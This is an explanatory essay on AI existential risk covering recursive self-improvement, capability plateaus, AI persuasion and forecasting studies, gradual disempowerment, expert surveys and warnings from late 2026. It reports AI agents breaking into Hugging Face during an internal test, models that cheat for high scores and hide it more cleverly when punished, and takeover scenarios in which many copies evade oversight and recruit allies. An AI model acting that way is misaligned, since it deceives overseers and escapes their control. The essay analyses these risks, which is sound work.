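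Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation in September that the loops aren't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Two months later, METR found the doubling at Anthropic. The two results are compatible, as the example shows, but they aren't fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR. The strengthening is the worrying part, because when a loop's strength is close to 1, even a small increase has a large effect.

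*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar number, which works like the reproduction number of a disease. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. According to the paper, a company could cross this threshold before anyone noticed faster progress, and progress can also be rapid below it. So METR's speed-up can't show by itself whether Anthropic has crossed it. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much each generation of models helps to build the next, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Some of the evidence that Anthropic removed may be relevant to these measurements.

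Naam's slower figures for OpenAI's agents seem to conflict with METR's, but he and METR studied different companies and different kinds of work, so both could be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between "narrow" ability at the benchmarks used in AI research and "broad" ability at other valuable work, and AI may be improving narrow ability much faster than broad ability. An AI that is excellent at raising test scores could keep producing models that are excellent at tests. This would still be recursive self-improvement, but a much less powerful kind than Good had in mind.

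The simple formula for r leaves out another feedback loop, in which better models earn companies more money, which they spend on more chips. Todd calculated in May that leading AI companies' revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This loop can keep progress going even if r is below 1, but it depends on customers and investors, who can't multiply their spending for long.

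METR's assessment doesn't show what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing at the time, though no faster than before. A slowdown in spending would therefore be a good test of whether AI research can sustain itself. If compute growth slows towards the end of the decade but progress keeps accelerating, the software loop will probably be the reason. If progress slows too, AI will have sped up research without overcoming its diminishing returns.

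## Whether a plateau in capability would remove the danger

AI could stop improving because the money runs out or good ideas become too hard to find. That would protect people from an existential catastrophe only if AI stopped improving before it became capable of causing one. The capability required depends partly on how much real-world power an AI system gains by becoming more intelligent.

### What extra intelligence can buy

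In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about the danger of AI. Pinker declined but explained his objections in an open letter, and Alexander replied with one of his own. Pinker thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He believes any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

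Alexander replies that intelligence is close enough to a single quantity for the argument to work. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and predicting elections, and he cites a study in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. AI may stay much weaker at some skills than at others, but if it keeps improving, he expects even its weakest skills to overtake people's. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that to happen right before AI reaches human level.

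Alexander has so far been more accurate than Pinker about how far language models would improve. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on Pinker's letter, says that he admits underestimating them. But better benchmark scores don't refute Pinker's point about observation and experiment. A system could surpass every human scientist and still have to wait weeks to learn whether a new drug kills mice.

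Pinker takes seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents, none of which requires an all-knowing machine. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama also stresses material limits. An AI might design an excellent water system for a poor city, but someone would still have to pay for the pipes, lay them, and overcome the officials who profit from the old system. Fukuyama has nonetheless grown more worried about AI as an existential threat, because of how much authority people may delegate to it. An agent that has to ask permission for everything isn't much use, so its owners have a reason to let it decide more. Material limits on what AI can build wouldn't stop people from giving it authority.

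Pinker's point becomes stronger if intelligence itself has diminishing returns, an idea that the writer Richard Hanania, in *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, discussed with him by email. The clearest examples are chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, a forecast stays useful for about:

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ)

δ is the error in the first measurement, and Δ is the error at which the forecast becomes useless. Suppose errors double every day and a temperature forecast is useless once it is 10 degrees out. If the first measurement is accurate to a tenth of a degree, the forecast lasts about 6.6 days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend it to 16.6 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 26.6. Each thousandfold improvement adds the same ten days. (In the real atmosphere the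 gain is smaller still, because errors in small features like single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones like storms.)

No amount of intelligence can overcome this limit, so a superintelligence couldn't plan a takeover by predicting everything that would happen over the next ten years. But people seize power without such forecasts. Similarly, a pilot can't predict the next minute of turbulence but can fly through it by constantly correcting the plane's course. In a contest, an AI system would also only need to predict and react better than its opponents, who face the same chaos. The example gives good reason to doubt stories in which an AI foresees every human move, but it doesn't show that greater intelligence stops bringing power.

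### Two skills with supposedly low ceilings

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers have since tested AI against experts at forecasting and persuasion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with almost 7,000 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person who was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up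 to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a conversation on a neutral topic did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The researchers brought back 43 of the debaters and coached them with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters' results improved by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

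The gap did close when the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

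This partly supports Pinker, because the AI won by saying more and doesn't seem to have understood people better than a champion debater does. But a plateau in intelligence wouldn't remove the advantage of saying more, since existing models already write this fast.

In another of the experiments, professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But only £1 was at stake, and nobody has shown that AI could persuade a guard to open a gate or an engineer to leave a dangerous system running.

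The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Anyone who wanted to change a country's politics this way would have to keep talking to its citizens. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, which makes this less of an obstacle.

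AI has also caught up in forecasting. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but AI might overtake them by mid-2027. By September, an AI had won the platform's seasonal cup, and others had come second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested AI had matched superforecasters.

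Those results are less decisive than they look. The cup had hundreds of entrants and wasn't a direct match against the platform's professionals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results. AI also seems weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI still does worse than the top superforecasters on these questions. These questions matter most to anyone choosing between plans, including a power-seeking AI system.

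Here too, AI's main advantage is the amount of work it can do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes an AI that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question, and estimates that a model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. So far, AI has matched the best forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them. We would see this result whether people were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict or AI was still on its way past them.

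Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting therefore still holds, but barely. Their prediction about persuasion looks more doubtful, although the experimenters didn't ask anyone to do something seriously against their own interests.

### How low a plateau would have to be

The danger that remains after a plateau depends heavily on how capable AI is when progress stops. GPT-6 Astra could take over AISI's Zero Energy network, but GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't. If progress had stopped at Sol, the network would have stayed safe from AI attacking on its own. A plateau now would come too late to protect it. The average return to extra capability may be shrinking, but a step that takes a system past a defence can still matter enormously.

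The level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous is probably lower for misuse than for loss of control. To escape human control, an AI system would have to plan over a long time, hide its actions and recover from its own mistakes. A malicious user can do much of that for it. When the system gets stuck, the user can restart it, correct it or give it an easier task.

An early plateau would also leave time for dangerous abilities to spread. While the best models keep improving, downloadable ones stay some months behind at hacking, and a developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. If the best models stopped improving, the downloadable ones would catch up and the head start would disappear. But attackers' tools would also stop changing every few months, so software that held up against the best model would probably stay safe for longer.

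The usual reply to hopes that a plateau would prevent loss of control is that many human-level systems could be dangerous even if none were a genius. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. In rough terms, if training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so the training compute could run about 300 million copies for a year.

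Different assumptions give a number of workers a thousand times smaller than Karnofsky's. Running a model takes about a third as much compute per token as training it, so the compute that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens can produce about 30 trillion. If a year of skilled work takes 100 million tokens, that is enough for 300,000 workers for a year. Even 300,000 tireless experts would be a formidable workforce, and their number would probably keep rising after a plateau in ability, as chips became cheaper and companies bought more of them.

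But to act as an army, a large number of copies would have to share an aim, or at least cooperate, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack managed only partly. The copies would also probably make the same mistakes. Pinker's limit still applies too, because a million scientists can't make bacteria grow faster. Karnofsky thinks the copies could earn money and recruit human allies until they had equipment that nobody could take from them. That would work only if people missed the warning signs, even with other AI systems (perhaps copies of the same model) helping them look, or couldn't agree on a response. So human-level ability could be enough for a takeover, but only if people had already let a very large number of copies run with little supervision.

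### Losing control without a takeover

Some researchers think humanity could lose control permanently even if no AI system ever tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is the most developed version of this argument.

One argument is that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. States that get most of their money from oil rather than taxes often pay less attention to their citizens. If AI did most of the work, every state could end up in a similar position. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to influence the law, and governments that depended on those companies for revenue would have little reason to resist. People might keep the right to vote but have less and less influence over what their governments do.

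In this scenario, AI needs only to be good enough and cheap enough to replace most people at work, not superintelligent or misaligned. A plateau above that level wouldn't remove the danger, because companies and governments would go on replacing people for years after the technology stopped improving.

One objection is that people would own the machines and have their own AI advisers, so they could see what was happening and vote to stop it. That seems likely to work in some countries. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a country that kept people in charge of its economy might fall behind one that didn't. But countries already accept economic disadvantages to protect things they value, such as shorter working weeks, without their rivals overrunning them. The argument gives good reasons to expect ordinary people to lose influence, but weaker reasons to think they could never get it back. It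 is most worrying when applied to armies, because falling behind can mean losing a war.

The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly everyone. If people still had to do a tenth of the essential work, those who did it could go on strike. METR found that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement, which suggests that people would keep much of this bargaining power if capability plateaued soon.

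In late November 2026, the same worry became a public argument about "Handoverism". Zvi writes in *AI #196* that the question is how anyone could build very powerful AI without ending up handing power to it. Many critics claim that a handover is Anthropic's actual plan, but Zvi thinks there is no plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the accusations at length.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an "accumulative" one. In the second kind, smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs gradually weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

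Societies can repair the damage AI causes, but this prevents collapse only if they repair it fast enough. Suppose, for illustration, that AI causes ten serious disruptions a year and society repairs a fifth of the accumulated damage each year. The damage grows towards the equivalent of 50 disruptions, the level at which yearly repairs equal yearly damage. If society repairs only a tenth each year, the damage grows towards 100 instead. If collapse becomes possible at 60, the first society never reaches that level, but the second reaches it in nine years.

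AI capability doesn't rise at all in this example. A plateau alone therefore wouldn't prevent an accumulative catastrophe, although it would give people time to get better at repairing the damage. Kasirzadeh's argument doesn't show which society resembles the real one, or that a collapse would be permanent. Many countries have recovered from wars and revolutions that did far more damage than AI has done so far.

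### What slow adoption delays

People who study how technology spreads often see slow adoption as protection in itself. American factories took about forty years after the first power stations to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* contrasts how technologies spread in the real world with the "frictionless environments of spreadsheets". A hospital that wants an AI to prescribe medicine has to test it, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable if it kills someone.

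Slow adoption is an obstacle to gradual disempowerment. It gives voters, unions and courts time to react, and it keeps AI out of some important jobs until people understand how it fails. It would also slow a ruler who wanted to replace his army with machines.

Slow adoption would do much less to stop criminals. The people who used ARTEX to attack Korean financial institutions didn't need a regulator's approval or a training programme for staff. AI companies also adopt their own products very quickly, since they build them and profit from using them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test inside OpenAI, so slow adoption by other businesses made no difference.

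Slow adoption can even make an attack worse, since criminals can start using a new model long before a cautious hospital has installed better defences. It would be safest for organisations to adopt AI quickly for finding and fixing software flaws but slowly for decisions that are hard to reverse. Market pressure alone won't reliably lead them to do this, because letting an AI agent make decisions saves money immediately, while better security saves money only if someone attacks.

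### Misuse and loss of control in three futures

In the table, an early plateau means AI stays close to its level in late 2026. A late plateau means AI stops improving only once it can do nearly all skilled work, including AI research, about as well as the best people. The judgements cover only existential danger. An attack that killed a million people could still happen in any of the three futures.

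| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Early plateau | Hacking ability keeps spreading, then defenders have time to catch up. Extinction remains very unlikely, because attackers would need far more than current AI offers. | More incidents like the one at Hugging Face are likely, but people can probably end them. Most institutions still need human workers. |
| Late plateau | A small group could use AI to replace soldiers and officials and make its rule permanent. AI could also help design new weapons. | Huge numbers of copies could make a takeover possible, and gradual disempowerment could run its full course. Researchers would at least have stable systems to study. |
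| Continued growth | New weapons could appear before anyone has prepared a defence, and whoever has the best AI could overpower everyone else. | Safety methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next. This is where a sudden and irreversible takeover is most plausible. |

An early plateau would help more against loss of control than against misuse, because it would keep AI below the level at which a lasting takeover looks feasible but leave attackers with tools that already work. A late plateau would offer much less protection from either danger.

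At first, nobody would know which of these futures they were in. The lull in the year after GPT-4 could have been mistaken for an early plateau until reasoning models ended it. A government that had relaxed its safeguards during that year would have had to rebuild them quickly.

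## How likely experts think a catastrophe is, and why they disagree

Nobody can predict where AI progress will stop, so researchers have asked experts how likely a catastrophe is. The answers range from almost zero to near certainty and depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and how they word the question.

### What AI researchers say

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, who wrote the objections to the argument about loss of control, leads the surveys. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the people invited. AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe ...". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public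 Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

The mean is three times the median because a few very high answers pull it up. If six people say 2%, three say 10% and one says 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 13.2%. People can make the risk sound more or less alarming by choosing which figure to quote. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are.

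Wording matters just as much. AI Impacts asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice as high as for AI causing such a disaster in any way, even though one cause can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered, which may explain part of the gap, but naming a cause probably also made the disaster easier to imagine.

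Timeline forecasts also depended on how the question was framed. The 2023 respondents gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that fully automate every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year difference as a framing effect. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so the respondents can't have had one consistent forecast in mind.

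AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for the extinction question, from 1,489 answers. The median had doubled from 5%, but the mean had hardly moved. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. The respondents also answered before reasoning models had spread and long before the attack on Hugging Face.

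Only about a tenth of the people invited to that survey replied. The figures are too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply, or too low if those researchers were tired of the subject and didn't. Self-selection can matter a lot. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the people who had chosen to attend gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question.

Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, and they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the survey's examples of a catastrophic outcome included financial losses of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

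### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists spent months trying to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The arguments did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

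It is unclear which group to believe. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a record on extinction. Superforecasters also did badly on one of the tournament's early tests, giving AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists had given it an 8.6% chance, which was closer but still very low.

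The institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, it asked them about AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

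The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round, from May and June 2026. The institute asked people how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked for one answer assuming AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming AI can by then match or beat the best people at both mental and physical work.

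| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures aren't estimates of existential risk, because they include disasters humanity could recover from, such as the death of a tenth of its people, and exclude an AI takeover that killed nobody.

Superforecasters doubt that AI will cause extinction, but they think it will probably do serious harm. The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%, while the public gave it only 35%.

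### What the two sides disagree about

In an "adversarial collaboration" published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for the sources of their disagreement. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

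Both groups thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important thinking tasks by 2100. They were also much closer about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Part of the dispute about this century may therefore be about how long people will have to get things right.

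The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent testers showing that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. If they were right, even strong evidence in the next few years would leave most of the disagreement in place.

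A much larger study, *Why They Disagree* (2026), compared what people say in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to split the arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026 into individual premises. They paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the points where each pair conflicted. They counted a point as a "root" if it didn't depend on another disagreement.

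About 40% of the roots of disagreement were about how one thing would cause another, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and only 11% were about values. Facts made up about 39% of the premises, so people disagreed about them much less than their share of the premises would suggest.

One of the study's examples compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping up, as they have with spam, and other AI systems helping people recover from failures. Yampolskiy replies that people can learn from a hacked computer but get no second chance after extinction. Koçak and colleagues sum up the wider debate as one between "design", the view that AI is a product its makers can predict and control, and "emergence",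 the view that its behaviour goes beyond what they understand.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the first stage of the analysis. But the podcast's host chose the guests, so they aren't a random sample of experts. The percentages are also based on counts of points of contradiction, so they don't measure how much each one changes anyone's estimate of the risk.

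No study divides the gap exactly between expected capability and expected control, but control seems to account for most of it, at least for forecasts that run to 2100. The groups in the adversarial collaboration gave almost the same chance of very capable AI, yet their estimates of catastrophe differed about 170-fold. On the 2026 panel, moving from slow progress to rapid progress raised the median expert's estimate for 2100 only fivefold. Even if the two groups had disagreed completely about speed, a fivefold difference would leave a gap of more than thirtyfold. (This is a rough comparison, because the panel was asked about mass death and the groups about existential catastrophe.)

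### Whether the numbers mean anything

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but AI has never caused human extinction and there is no good theory of how it would. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their record on ordinary questions doesn't show whether they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

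Public disputes in the autumn of 2026 revived the objection to putting a number on the risk. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at over 10%. Big Technology, an industry newsletter, called the risk "completely unquantifiable" and said that adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics.

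RAND thought it possible that an AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. *Breakthrough Journal* asks why such an AI couldn't also build more nuclear warheads. The criticism is fair, though it suggests that RAND may have been too optimistic about nuclear war.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models answered the 2023 survey question. Kauk warns that their answers aren't independent judgements and probably echo published polls. A model can evidently produce a plausible number with no evidence of its own, and people who have read the same polls may sometimes do the same.

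The usual reply is that governments and companies have to act anyway, and any choice they make involves an assumption about the risk. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, and a monitoring scheme would halve its probability for $10 billion. The scheme is worth the money if the chance of disaster is above 0.02%. A pause in AI development that also halved the probability but cost $5 trillion would be worth it only above 10%. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the worried group put it at 20%. Both groups should therefore be willing to pay for the monitoring, but only the worried group should want the pause.

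Narayanan and Kapoor are right that many precautions make sense without an accurate probability of catastrophe. But the case for the most expensive ones depends on that probability, and someone still has to decide whether to take them, even without an estimate. Experts' estimates are most useful for seeing which decisions would change if the estimates were wrong.

### The warnings of November 2026

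METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, led several well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

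Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given the AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030. They took METR's report to mean that AI was already making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The chance of that happening by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

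The simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use measurements from Anthropic or assume that METR's estimate is right. If METR has overestimated the effect of AI, many of the dates will be too early.

Paul Christiano's warning got the most attention. He co-invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback, led safety at the US government's AI agency, and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September. That month, he said there was a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* gives his September estimates as 4% within one year and 15% within three.

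By November he was more worried. In lectures in Toronto, he said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and neither an ordinary person nor a president could stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

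Christiano's 10% estimate, which is for an actual takeover, is easy to confuse with other figures he has given. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he forecasts AI's capability, giving a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He has also compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip, but only if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

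*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) sets out Christiano's reasons for concern. He expects AI to automate AI research soon, and he thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes only teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He also thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely. Those are very large differences, but he's right that the agents had already shown much of the teamwork a takeover would require.

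Ajeya Cotra, the METR forecaster, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate badly needed more and better evidence. Mother Jones, which quoted her, notes that she and Christiano are married and that the AI safety community is small and closely connected. Their warnings, and those of the AI Futures Project, shouldn't count as independent confirmations of one another.

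Others took METR's report seriously but thought people had overreacted to it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also thinks people shocked by the report should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had been saying much the same thing.

The best evidence against the shortest timelines came from OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data than Anthropic and, on a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. This doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, but it suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may not apply to the whole industry. It also fits Naam's view that forecasts based on benchmarks have predicted much more than agents can do in real work.

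### Who gains from warning and reassuring

Many people suspect that warnings of extinction are advertising, meant to make AI products sound powerful. Big Technology argues that they would be terrible marketing, since they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as AI companies need to grow. It adds that whistleblowers can get book deals and jobs by speaking out. The warnings don't seem to have frightened investors much. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began on 19 November.

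People who offer reassurance can have financial interests too. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes a Washington Post editorial that urged scepticism about the warnings, and notes that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI company in 2025. Companies that sell AI also benefit if governments see no need to regulate it. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic published that report less than three months before it sold its shares.

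METR also has ties to AI companies. It takes no money from them, but it depends on them for access. One co-author of its report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and turned it down. Mother Jones, which reported this, discloses that its own parent company is suing OpenAI.

According to Smartmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers of an interview series about AI risk to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. That is good advice, but suspicion can't settle who is right, because most people who know these systems well have worked for the companies or need their cooperation. Evidence that outsiders can check would help much more, but Anthropic removed most of that evidence from METR's report.
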